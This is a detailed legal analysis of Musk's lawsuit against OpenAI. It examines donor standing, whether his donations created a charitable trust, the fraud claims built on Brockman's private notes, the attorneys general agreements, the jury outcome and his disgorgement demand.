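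The terms may have come from the funds, since a fund owns its money and could presumably give it to a charity on terms. But that would make the fund the settlor, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that Vanguard, Fidelity or YC.org had set any.

It makes more sense to think of the conditions as binding OpenAI rather than the funds. Musk's gift to Vanguard would be unconditional, and Vanguard could reject his advice, but OpenAI would still owe him what it had promised about how it would use any money it received. The judges in *Pinkert* left some room for this argument. Beeler wrote that the result might have been different if the fund had broken specific promises to the donor. Judge Daniel Bress, who wrote separately on appeal, observed that Pinkert had not accused Schwab of misleading him into opening the account.

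Gonzalez Rogers did not set out this explanation, and it has problems of its own. A promise from OpenAI to Musk about how it would use someone else's money closely resembles a contract, and he was no longer claiming that they had one. The explanation also requires a court to treat him as the settlor of property he did not own when OpenAI received it. OpenAI cited a leading treatise on trusts for the rule that a settlor must have a definite interest in the property, and said that no court had ever let a donor to a fund or fiscal sponsor bring this kind of claim against the charity it supported. On existing authority, OpenAI had the stronger argument on this point.

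### What legal scholars said about donor standing

Much of the scholarly comment predates the January order, and some of it predates section 94. OpenAI quoted a 2005 article by the law professor Iris Goodwin, who wrote that nearly all modern American authorities denied donors standing to enforce a restricted gift to a public charity unless they had expressly kept a right to get it back. The American Law Institute published its new rule in section 94 seven years later, so the balance of authority has shifted at least somewhat since her article.

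*Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) quoted Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School as saying that a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting "without a binding legal contract", any more than a parent can choose a grown child's career. But Tewari thought the emails between Musk and the other founders were ambiguous enough to need a trial. Calderón Gómez likewise told Fortune that Musk's case had some merit, because courts might disapprove of how OpenAI was giving up its nonprofit form.

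Support for donor standing rests largely on doubts about how much attorneys general can do. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article that treats *L.B. Research* as a recent case, says the decision appears to start a move towards letting donors sue. It argues that an attorney general's office with limited resources cannot make charitable gifts a priority, but recognises that charities also need protection from vexatious suits by minor donors. The Philanthropy Roundtable, which published *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, campaigns for donors and has promoted a model bill in several states to give them a way to sue. Its push for the bill suggests that donors cannot already sue everywhere.

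### What the attorneys general did in October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not need to prove a special interest, and both had been examining OpenAI's restructuring. They announced the results soon after OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment on 17 October 2025.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after the restructuring. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, announced her "Statement of No Objection" on 28 October in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The statement entitles her to advance notice of significant changes in OpenAI's governance.

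JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* summarises more of the Delaware terms. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit and put safety and security ahead of its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit keeps its access to OpenAI's research and intellectual property. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a new product, and that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board. The newspaper also quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

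Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, was just as dismissive, saying that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers did not mention either agreement in the January order. Under *Holt*, the agreements could not have settled standing anyway, because the attorney general in that case had also reviewed the charity's plans and declined to object.

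The agreements do, however, illustrate a drawback of donor suits. Two public officials had negotiated terms for OpenAI's future, and a single donor was asking a court to go further. Traynor had considered a similar worry in 1964, when he wrote that suits by trustees would not usurp the attorney general's role because the attorney general would have to be a party to any such suit and would represent the public in it.

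## Whether the donations created a charitable trust

Even with standing to bring the claim, Musk still had to prove that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it. Gonzalez Rogers took the requirements for a charitable trust from *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve*, a 1999 California appeal decision. The settlor must have shown an intention to create a trust, and the trust must have property and a charitable purpose.

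Most of the requirements for a charitable trust caused little difficulty. Musk had given money, which is property, and nobody disputed that he had given it to charity. The Third Restatement of Trusts lists the advancement of knowledge as a charitable purpose and allows others, since what benefits a community changes with time and place. OpenAI objected that Musk had never tied his money to a specific purpose. This objection also applied to the intention requirement, because a donor who simply wants to support a charity has not shown an intention to create a trust.

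### The hospital example

The Restatement illustrates the rule with a gift to an institution such as a hospital. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million without saying what it is for, the gift does not create a trust. The hospital may spend the money on nurses, equipment or a new roof, though its founding documents still require it to do charitable work. If the donor gives the $1 million "to support medical research", the gift creates a trust, and the hospital would breach it by spending the money on a roof.

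In the January order, which FindLaw reproduces, Gonzalez Rogers also quoted a comment that a trust "need not designate a specific charitable purpose". This is consistent with the hospital example because the comment deals with a donor who gives money to a trustee and lets the trustee choose the charity. The trustee's role already makes it clear that there is a trust. When the money goes straight to a charity, only the specific purpose distinguishes a trust from an ordinary donation.

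OpenAI said Musk's money was like the first gift to the hospital, general support for an organisation whose mission he shared. Musk said it was like the second, because he had attached the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Neither comparison is exact. A gift for research determines which of its activities a hospital must fund, whereas Musk's terms concerned what kind of organisation OpenAI would be.

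### What OpenAI's accounts showed

OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no donations with restrictions of this kind. OpenAI pointed out in its motion that the tax authorities define a donor's restriction as more specific than the broad limits in a charity's founding documents. Musk had access to the filings and did not object to them. This is useful evidence for OpenAI but hardly conclusive, because the filings record how OpenAI classified the gifts, not what Musk told its leaders when he made them.

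OpenAI argued that the only restrictions Musk's lawyers could identify matched its public commitments, such as those in its incorporation papers and charter, and that every donor gives subject to such commitments. It cited *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, in which Connecticut's highest court held in 2023 that a charity receiving a gift for its general purposes need only follow its charter or articles of incorporation. OpenAI also called Musk's deposition testimony "dispositive" against him, but Gonzalez Rogers cited a passage from it as the source of Musk's two terms.

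Those terms went further than the 2015 incorporation papers, in which OpenAI promised to seek open source only "when applicable". In April 2020 OpenAI amended the papers to remove the reference to open source, promising instead to seek to "distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable. Musk was still paying for OpenAI's office space at the time.

The amendment helps explain why a trust would matter, because a charity can rewrite its stated purposes, but doing so would not ordinarily release it from a trust over money it had already received. The amendment also made Musk's claim harder to prove, since he could not use such heavily qualified documents to show an unconditional promise.

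Musk argued that the rule about general gifts applied only to members of the public, not to a charity's founders. Gonzalez Rogers called this argument "novel, and unsupported" and found no need to rule on it.

### The emails behind the "toss-up"

Donors who want to control how a charity uses their money usually sign a gift agreement. The Philanthropy Roundtable observed that the "founding agreement" Musk described would be something rarer, a contract among individuals to form a nonprofit. When he asked for an injunction in November 2024, he had neither document. He relied on emails and some later social media posts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed in its March 2025 order:

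| Date | What the founders wrote | How far it supports a condition on Musk's gifts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman outlined a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all" | Shows a shared plan before Musk gave any money |
| December 2015 | Musk congratulated the founders on a great beginning | Very little |
| February 2016 | Musk urged Altman to do whatever it took to hire people who could compete with Google's DeepMind | Very little |
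| March 2016 | Brockman described OpenAI's altruistic aims, and Musk replied, "Sounds good" | Shows agreement on aims, but no condition |
| April 2016 | Musk wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and that this was why they had created OpenAI | Shows his purpose, but no condition |
| August 2017 | Zilis described a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed, and Musk told her to encourage them to "go start a company" | Shows that he objected to their proposal |
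| September 2017 | Musk refused to give more money without a firm commitment to stay a nonprofit, and Altman said he remained enthusiastic about that structure | States a condition clearly, but late |
| 2023 and 2024 | Musk complained on X that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins | Little, since he had stopped giving in 2020 |

The September 2017 exchange is the most helpful of these emails for Musk, but he had already given most of his money by then. On its own, it could set terms only for his later payments, which went mainly towards the office space. A juror could still treat it as evidence of an understanding that had existed from the start. The judge's summary of the emails doesn't mention open source, so Musk had less support for an open-source term than for a nonprofit one.

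Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive". She rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence its leaders had sought Musk's donations on the basis of these commitments. But she also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She called his chances a toss-up, which was not enough for an injunction. Tewari, the Delaware law professor, similarly asked in an interview with Meyer that week whether Altman's September 2017 reply gave Musk a valid claim or was only "an illusory promise".

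The judge also quoted a rule from *L.B. Research* that courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, which the recipient forfeits if it breaks the condition. This did not help Musk much, because courts use the rule to decide what kind of binding gift a donor made, and OpenAI denied that the gift was binding in any special way.

The rest of her analysis favoured Musk, provided there was a trust. Preventing a breach would then be in the public interest, and she saw nothing unfair in making OpenAI keep its corporate form while the case moved quickly to trial. She also agreed that the public would suffer irreparable harm if money that donors had deducted from their taxes helped pay for a charity's conversion into a business. Musk's chance of getting an order to block the conversion therefore depended mainly on whether a trust existed.

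### Why the claim went to trial

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found in one sentence that there was a triable issue over whether Musk had attached his two terms to the donations. His sworn testimony about them was enough at that stage. She did not discuss OpenAI's tax filings and accounts, which at most contradicted his testimony.

She found no case law to support OpenAI's argument that, to create a trust, a donor must add something to what the charity already does. She wrote that medical research is "intertwined in the fabric" of a research hospital, yet a gift for medical research still creates a trust. She thought the same was true of a gift made on condition that a nonprofit, open-source organisation stay that way.

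She was right that a donor's terms can restate a purpose the charity already has. Donors often attach terms to stop a charity from changing later. For example, a donor who cares about research may choose a hospital that already does it. If the law required the terms to add a new purpose, that donor could not protect the gift.

But OpenAI was reasonably concerned about the consequences, since most donors want a charity to stay true to its mission. If that wish were enough to create a trust, nearly every gift would create one, and because Gonzalez Rogers had also held that settlors can sue, nearly every donor could take a charity to court. The rule about general gifts would then mean very little. Her ruling avoids this only if courts require proof that the donor made the mission a condition of the gift, and most of Musk's early emails show only agreement about the mission.

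### What the jurors heard about the law

The judge gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions on 14 May 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*, she told them that a donation to a charity creates a trust if it is for specific purposes, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. She used the hospital example again, but this time the specific gift was to support medical research "on a particular disease".

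The example of funding research on one disease was narrower than the one in the January order, where medical research in general was enough. The difference probably favoured OpenAI, because a juror who compared Musk's gift with the narrower example might well have thought "open source and nonprofit" too broad a purpose. The January example would have made the comparison easier for Musk.

Musk also made an argument that did not depend on the hospital example. His complaint cited section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which covers requests for charitable donations, as the source of a duty to use contributions for the "declared charitable purposes" for which a charity had sought them. If the statute applied, he could rely on what OpenAI's leaders said when they asked for money, and would not need to show what terms he had set when he gave it. That would have helped him,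 because OpenAI had declared its purposes publicly and he had no gift agreement.

OpenAI had objected to this in its motion for summary judgment. It said the statute only restated existing trust law, and it cited federal decisions from 2004 and 2016 that left enforcement to the attorney general or someone the attorney general had authorised. It also said the statute did not cover requests for money within a charity's membership. Musk had sworn that he was a member of OpenAI from its founding until February 2018, and OpenAI said it had not asked him for donations after that. If both points were correct, the statute applied to none of his gifts.

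Gonzalez Rogers did not address the statute in the January order, and the parties disputed it again during the trial. Both sides filed briefs on it on 30 April, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Musk maintained that the requests from OpenAI and Altman fell "squarely within the scope of the statute". OpenAI saw "no legal or factual basis" for the theory and asked the judge to keep it from the jury. Piedmont Exedra's account of the jury instructions mentions only the test of general and specific purposes, so the judge may have granted OpenAI's request, but the account does not confirm this.

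### The evidence about Musk's purpose

Musk testified first. He told jurors that Altman had reassured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI was committed to being open source and a charity, according to Courthouse News. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, had argued in his opening statement that Musk's donations formed a trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit permanently.

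By the end of the trial, Musk's side was describing the purpose somewhat differently. Piedmont Exedra summarised it as the safe development of AI on an open-source basis, for the benefit of humanity and not for anyone's financial enrichment. This description was closer to OpenAI's 2015 incorporation papers than the two terms in the January order were. That made it easier for Musk's side to document, but also easier for OpenAI to dismiss as its general mission.

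William Savitt, who represented OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, tried to show that Musk had never insisted on a nonprofit. The Next Web's *"They stole a charity." "He didn't get his way"* describes an email from Zilis to Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, that Savitt showed the jurors. It outlined two possible structures for OpenAI, either putting everything into a B corporation (a business with a social mission) or creating an ordinary corporation alongside the nonprofit. Savitt argued that Musk had supported a for-profit "so long as he was in control" and had never said OpenAI must remain purely nonprofit.

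The second claim is hard to reconcile with Musk's September 2017 email, in which he told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". OpenAI could answer that he was bargaining for control. His interest in a for-profit in 2017 also does not prove that he attached no terms in 2016, because people sometimes want to change terms they have set, but it does make it harder to believe that he regarded nonprofit status as permanent.

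In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, ridiculed the idea that Musk's donations came with "specific strings attached" that would last forever. She said no testimony or document showed any restriction on them, and called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Given the emails, her claim that nothing corroborated Musk was an overstatement, but her point about the absence of written restrictions was better supported. Molo concentrated on Altman's honesty, telling the jurors that the defendants could not win if they did not trust him. This was only a partial answer on the trust claim, because Musk had to prove that he had set terms for his donations, and doubts about Altman could not prove that.

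### Museums, banks and $200 billion

In his opening statement, Molo explained the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI to a nonprofit museum. The museum may open a gift shop, he said, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos". Molo thereby conceded that OpenAI could have a for-profit subsidiary, so the alleged breach had to come later. He placed it at Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023.

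Musk's side objected that this deal gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. It also pointed to the insiders' equity, which Piedmont Exedra put at $30 billion for Brockman and $7 billion for Sutskever, and to OpenAI's deals with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested heavily. Molo also told the jurors that OpenAI had failed to open source its technology or put safety first.

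The museum comparison fits 2019 at least as well as 2023. If the Picassos were OpenAI's staff and intellectual property, the January order describes their transfer to the for-profit among the events of 2019. Molo had good reason to emphasise 2023, because an earlier breach would have made it harder to show that Musk had sued in time.

OpenAI's main answer was that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was wealthy and would use its money for its mission. The Foundation was worth about $200 billion by the time of the trial, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. Molo replied that the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. He added that someone who steals $1 million from a bank cannot defend himself by saying that he left $100 million behind.

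One weakness of the bank comparison is that a bank has its money before the robber arrives, while OpenAI's nonprofit had nothing close to $200 billion before outside investors came in. It reported about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. Molo suggested that the Foundation might have had even more without the breach, but donations on that scale could hardly have paid for the same growth.

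Still, the Foundation's wealth is a good defence only if Musk gave for the general purpose of helping AI benefit humanity, which a $200 billion charity with that mission appears to serve. If he gave on condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit, the money does not excuse a breach, because *Holt* requires a charity to keep to its original purposes. The jurors would have had to decide what the trust required before deciding whether OpenAI had breached it.

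No court has decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust or, if they did, whether OpenAI breached it. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the form because they found that Musk had sued too late, although it also described the verdict as a finding that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman "did not breach Elon Musk's charitable trust". Gonzalez Rogers also dismissed the claims because Musk had sued too late.

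## The fraud claims and the assurances of 2017 and 2018

On the charitable trust claim, Musk had to show what terms he had attached to his gifts. His fraud claim depended on what Altman and Brockman told him after he had made most of those gifts, and on whether they meant it. He accused them of promissory fraud, which is making a promise with no intention of keeping it, to get someone to rely on it. According to Musk, they assured him in late 2017 and early 2018 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while secretly planning to turn it into a business.

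### How a promise can be a false statement

California law has five requirements for fraud. In the January order, which FindLaw reproduces, Gonzalez Rogers took them from *Small v. Fritz Companies*, a 2003 decision of the state's Supreme Court:

- a misrepresentation, which can be a false statement, a concealment or a failure to disclose something
- knowledge that it was false
- an intention to make the other person rely on it
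- justifiable reliance by that person
- resulting damage

A promise made in bad faith can count as the false statement of fact on this list, even though a promise is about the future. The same court explained why in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996). Anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it, and a person's intention is a fact about the present. Someone who promises without that intention has therefore misstated a fact.

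Under the rule, Altman did not commit fraud if he meant what he told Musk in September 2017 and changed his mind a year later. Musk therefore had to prove what Altman and Brockman intended when they gave their assurances, which is usually hard to do. But Brockman had kept private notes, which Musk calls a diary, and Musk's lawyers obtained them when the two sides exchanged evidence.

### The for-profit talks of summer 2017

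Musk had doubts about the nonprofit structure before OpenAI existed. In November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary corporation with "a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. The subject came up again in July 2017, as the founders realised how much computing power they would need. Brockman told Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, Brockman emailed Musk a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit research and hardware business in 2018, and Musk replied that he had a "tentative game plan" of his own.

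The talks broke down over control. Zilis reported on 4 September that Musk seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent of the new company. On 15 September he set up a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as a possible home for OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected his terms because they would have given him unilateral control of its technology.

Brockman's notes from that month show that he was also thinking about his own position. He called the moment the "only chance we have to get out from Elon", asked himself what would take him "to $1B", and worried that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics". The notes are weak evidence of deceit, because Musk was openly negotiating for a majority stake in the same for-profit, though they look bad for someone running a charity. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he wanted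 to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

The two sides also disagree about the phrase "philanthropic endeavor" in Brockman's notes of a September call. Musk's lawyers quoted it to show he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic, and Gonzalez Rogers used it in her account of the facts. In the longer extract that OpenAI published, Musk asks how to move "from non-profit to something" essentially philanthropic that would be a B corporation or an ordinary corporation. He adds that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". OpenAI's reading is better, because Musk was describing a business with charitable aims, though he did want the nonprofit to survive alongside it.

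The date when Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla is less clear. The January order describes the proposal among the events of 2017 but later dates it to February 2018, citing the same exhibit both times. OpenAI says he began pressing for a merger with Tesla in the autumn of 2017, so he may well have raised the idea more than once. Either date is awkward for Musk, because he was suggesting that a carmaker absorb the charity at a time when he says he was relying on it to stay a nonprofit.

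### Musk's ultimatum and the replies

Musk ended the for-profit talks in an email on 20 September 2017, refusing to fund OpenAI further without "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue" with that structure and that Altman was "great with keeping" it.

Musk's complaint based the fraud claim on these two messages. When the judge ruled on the complaint in May 2025, she let the claim proceed, though she called it a "toss-up" whether he had identified legally binding promises. OpenAI cited that remark in its motion for summary judgment.

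In the motion, OpenAI argued that the assurances were, "at best, expressions of present feeling". It cited decisions holding that vague promises and statements of opinion cannot support a fraud claim. In one, a federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that a defendant's claim to be "committed" to a company was too vague to be fraudulent. OpenAI also pointed out that most of the money Musk gave came before he received any of these assurances.

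Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in a few sentences. She held that the statements concerned a potential fact, the "existence and maintenance" of OpenAI's nonprofit structure. She wrote that their timing might affect Musk's damages or the filing deadline, but not whether they could count as misrepresentations. She did not discuss the decisions about vague promises.

The stronger of OpenAI's two points was that Altman's reply was vague. Musk had demanded a firm commitment, and Altman had responded with enthusiasm. A juror could have treated the reply as a commitment because it answered a demand for one, or could have noticed that Altman avoided the word. But calling the reply an expression of feeling was not a complete defence. Under *Lazar*, a person's state of mind is a fact, so false enthusiasm could still be fraud if Musk reasonably understood it as a promise.

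### Brockman's notes of November 2017

The most damaging notes date from 6 November 2017, more than six weeks after Musk's ultimatum. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote about Musk that "we want him out". He expected that making OpenAI a for-profit would lead to a nasty fight, in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

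Brockman and Sutskever also met Musk around this time and presented ways to raise more charitable money. Brockman recorded that they told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise funds within the nonprofit. After the meeting, he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit" and that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

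Musk's lawyers presented the notes as proof that his co-founders "secretly had other plans" and that Brockman worried about hiding them. In a response published on 16 January 2026, the day after the January order, OpenAI said that "committed" referred to a specific set of demands. According to OpenAI, Zilis had told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing a non-solicitation agreement. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and later create a for-profit without his approval, so they never accepted. On this account, Brockman was explaining to himself why he should not make a promise he might break.

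Some of the surrounding text supports OpenAI. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman wrote that they should tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to "see the fundraising landscape". He also wrote that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla, and listed a well-funded nonprofit as their second choice, ahead of quitting to start something new.

But OpenAI chose the extracts and left gaps in them, and its explanation fits the "weren't honest" passage less well. OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a B corporation, but the dishonesty Brockman described was about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". Musk may have known that they liked a for-profit without knowing that they wanted one without him.

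The notes also have limits as evidence for Musk. Brockman wrote the November entries well after the September assurances, so they do not directly show what he intended in September, although the word "still" suggests that he had wanted a for-profit all along. They are more useful for judging what he told Musk from November onwards. He continued to reassure Musk through January 2018, calling "the moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool, but he promised only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

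OpenAI also says that in mid-January Musk agreed to a plan to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering (a public sale of digital tokens) that would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. He withdrew his support by the end of the month. If that account is right, he is unlikely to have understood the assurances to rule out all for-profit subsidiaries.

The notes also prove little about Altman. In his 6 November notes, Brockman wrote that Altman told the other two "let's figure out the b-corp" if they would not be happy with the nonprofit. This suggests Altman would have accepted either structure, so his enthusiasm for the nonprofit in September could have been real.

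Gonzalez Rogers held that a juror could infer an intention to deceive from Brockman's notes, but she cited no similar evidence about Altman's private thoughts. Brockman wrote that a statement of commitment would be a lie if they were running a B corporation three months later. The judge quoted the whole passage in her account of the facts, but in her analysis she left out the condition and wrote only that the statement would be "a lie", which favoured Musk. A juror could reasonably have read the note as she did, though OpenAI could have shown jurors the full sentence.

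### Whether Musk relied on the assurances

To prove fraud, Musk had to show that he relied on the assurances and that it was reasonable to do so. OpenAI thought his deposition testimony ruled out both. Musk said that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". He also testified that he felt he was being tricked, and that he began to suspect the others' "real goal" was a closed-source company that made as much profit as possible.

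OpenAI compared Musk with the plaintiff in *Major v. Ocean Spray Cranberries*, a 2015 decision by a federal court in California. She could not have relied on a statement she testified she had never believed. OpenAI added that Musk had stopped his quarterly gifts, which made up most of his funding, in August 2017, a month before Altman's email.

Musk answered that he had voiced his doubts and that Altman and Brockman had then reassured him. He testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was" and that it would continue its mission as a nonprofit, open-source company. He kept paying towards its office rent until September 2020.

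Gonzalez Rogers left the dispute to a jury. Under California law, whether reliance was reasonable is a question of fact except in the rare case where the undisputed evidence allows only one answer. She held that Musk's testimony did not "conclusively establish" that he knew in 2017 that he could not rely on what the others told him. There was also evidence of repeated efforts to reassure him, and he went on to give OpenAI millions of dollars.

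She was right that suspicion does not exclude reliance. A donor who fears a trick may ask for an assurance because he is suspicious, and may keep giving because he gets one. Musk's testimony, read in his favour, was different from that of someone who never believed a statement at all.

Still, the payments are weaker evidence of reliance than they first appear. Musk began paying for the office space in September 2016, a year before the assurances, so jurors would have had to decide whether he would have stopped paying without the assurances. He had also said he would provide further funding only after a firm commitment, yet he never resumed the quarterly gifts. OpenAI could ask why he continued only the rent if he believed he had received that commitment. Jurors might have found that he relied on the assurances to some extent, but the money he gave because of them would have been a fairly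 small part of his $38 million.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for fraud claims, and the judge left that to the jury as well.

### Why constructive fraud depended on the trust

Constructive fraud is a misleading breach of duty by someone in a position of trust, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Both sides accepted a four-part test: a fiduciary or confidential relationship; an act, omission or concealment that breaches the resulting duty; reliance; and damage. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another's interests, such as a trustee.

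This claim could have been easier for Musk to prove, since he would not have needed Brockman's notes to show intent. He could also have relied on what OpenAI did not tell him. Altman sent him a draft announcement when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved.

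But a charity is not ordinarily a fiduciary for its donors, so Musk based the duty on the alleged charitable trust and on section 17510.8, the California statute on charitable solicitations. OpenAI argued that the claim must fail along with the trust claim, because Musk had no fiduciary relationship with OpenAI without a trust he could enforce. It cited a 2015 decision in a case against Brigham Young University, in which the Utah Court of Appeals held that only the attorney general could bring claims "aimed at enforcing" donors' intentions, whatever the donors called those claims.

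Gonzalez Rogers accepted that the constructive fraud and trust claims were connected. She had already allowed the trust claim to proceed, so she allowed the constructive fraud claim too, in a single paragraph. She did not explain why any duty under the trust would have been owed to Musk rather than to the public. The constructive fraud claim added little to the trust claim, because at trial Musk would have had to prove the trust first and then reliance and damage as well.

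### Why Musk dropped both claims

MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026) reported on 21 April that Musk had agreed in court filings to drop both fraud claims and had promised to seek no award for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled. Gonzalez Rogers had been concerned that he would use the trial to enrich himself. She dismissed the two claims on 24 April, the Friday before jury selection, as Stempel reported for Reuters.

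Musk said he dropped the fraud claims because the trust and unjust enrichment claims related "most directly" to his goal of making OpenAI follow its charitable mission, according to a filing quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The decision also fit his promise to take no money. The fraud claims concerned harm to Musk himself, and it would have been odd to ask jurors to decide how far he had been deceived while declining compensation.

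*Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) includes OpenAI's general position that the lawsuit was baseless harassment, but no response to the withdrawal itself. It also mentions OpenAI's complaint about a "legal ambush", which came from a filing two weeks earlier, on 10 April, and concerned Musk's new list of remedies (OpenAI, 2026). In that filing, OpenAI still counted both fraud claims among those set for trial.

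The withdrawal probably cost Musk little money. A plaintiff who proves fraud can sometimes win punitive damages. But Musk was no longer seeking compensatory damages for his own losses, and Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that he could not get punitive damages without them, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World explained. He also no longer had to prove that he had relied on the assurances, so OpenAI could not defeat a claim simply by showing that he had never believed them.

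Musk gave up the claim for which Brockman's notes were most useful, and with it the chance of a finding that Altman and Brockman had lied to him. His lawyers used the notes at trial anyway. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that on 4 May Brockman described the entries as expressions of frustration rather than a concrete plan, and Musk's lawyer asked how often he had rehearsed that explanation. The next day, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went back through the notes with Brockman, including the "morally bankrupt" entry, so that he could present them more favourably, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial*. The jurors could consider the notes when deciding whether to believe Brockman, but they no longer had to decide whether he had committed fraud.

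## Unjust enrichment and what Musk asked the court to order

Musk's claim that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had been unjustly enriched also went to the jury. To win on it, he had to show that the defendants received a benefit at his expense and that it would be unjust for them to keep it. He did not have to prove that anyone had lied to him or that his gifts had created a trust.

In a quasi-contract claim like this one, the judge treats the recipient of a benefit as having agreed to return it. In the January order, which FindLaw reproduces, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a defendant might have obtained the benefit by mistake, fraud, coercion or request. If a bank pays money into the wrong person's account, that person has to return it even though they never promised to. Musk's claim was less straightforward because he had meant to give his money away. He said OpenAI had accepted it on an understanding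 that it later ignored.

### Why the claim against OpenAI survived

OpenAI argued that Musk had chosen to sue for fraud and could not also demand his money back in quasi-contract for the same conduct. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the two claims involved different facts. The fraud claim concerned what OpenAI's leaders told Musk before and after he donated, while the unjust enrichment claim concerned their failure to comply with an "implied agreement."

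That description closely resembles the implied contract Musk had given up three months earlier. A quasi-contract doesn't need a real agreement, yet the judge relied on one to distinguish the claim from fraud. The distinction also meant that Musk had two years to file the claim instead of the three he would have had for fraud, because he conceded at the hearing that it was a quasi-contract claim.

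OpenAI also argued that Musk had never expected payment. It relied on *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 appeals decision about quantum meruit, which is a claim for the reasonable value of work done without an agreed price. The plaintiff must show that both sides expected the work to be paid for. OpenAI seemed to drop this argument in its last brief, then revived it at the hearing. Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule covers services and that Musk's claim did not concern any services he had provided. Her reasoning was sensible for his donations, since a donor who says a charity broke its word is not seeking payment for work, but it became awkward for Musk when his expert estimated the claim's value.

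### Why the same claim failed against Microsoft

Musk had given his money to OpenAI, not to Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers relied on *Roadrunner v. T.G.S. Transport*, a 2021 decision in which a federal court in California rejected a similar claim for the same reason.

Musk could still pursue Microsoft's gains through the aiding and abetting claim. The judge cited *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), in which the California Court of Appeal held that people who help someone breach a fiduciary duty can be made to give up their profits.

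The dismissal made Musk's task somewhat harder. He had argued that for unjust enrichment it was enough that Microsoft should have known about the wrong, but for aiding and abetting he had to prove that it actually knew.

### From $38 million to $134 billion

On 16 January, the day after the order, Musk's lawyers told the court that he wanted between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). He was asking for disgorgement, which takes away a defendant's gains from a wrong instead of repaying the plaintiff's loss, though news coverage generally called it damages. Musk had lost $38 million at most, so the amount depended on what OpenAI and Microsoft had gained.

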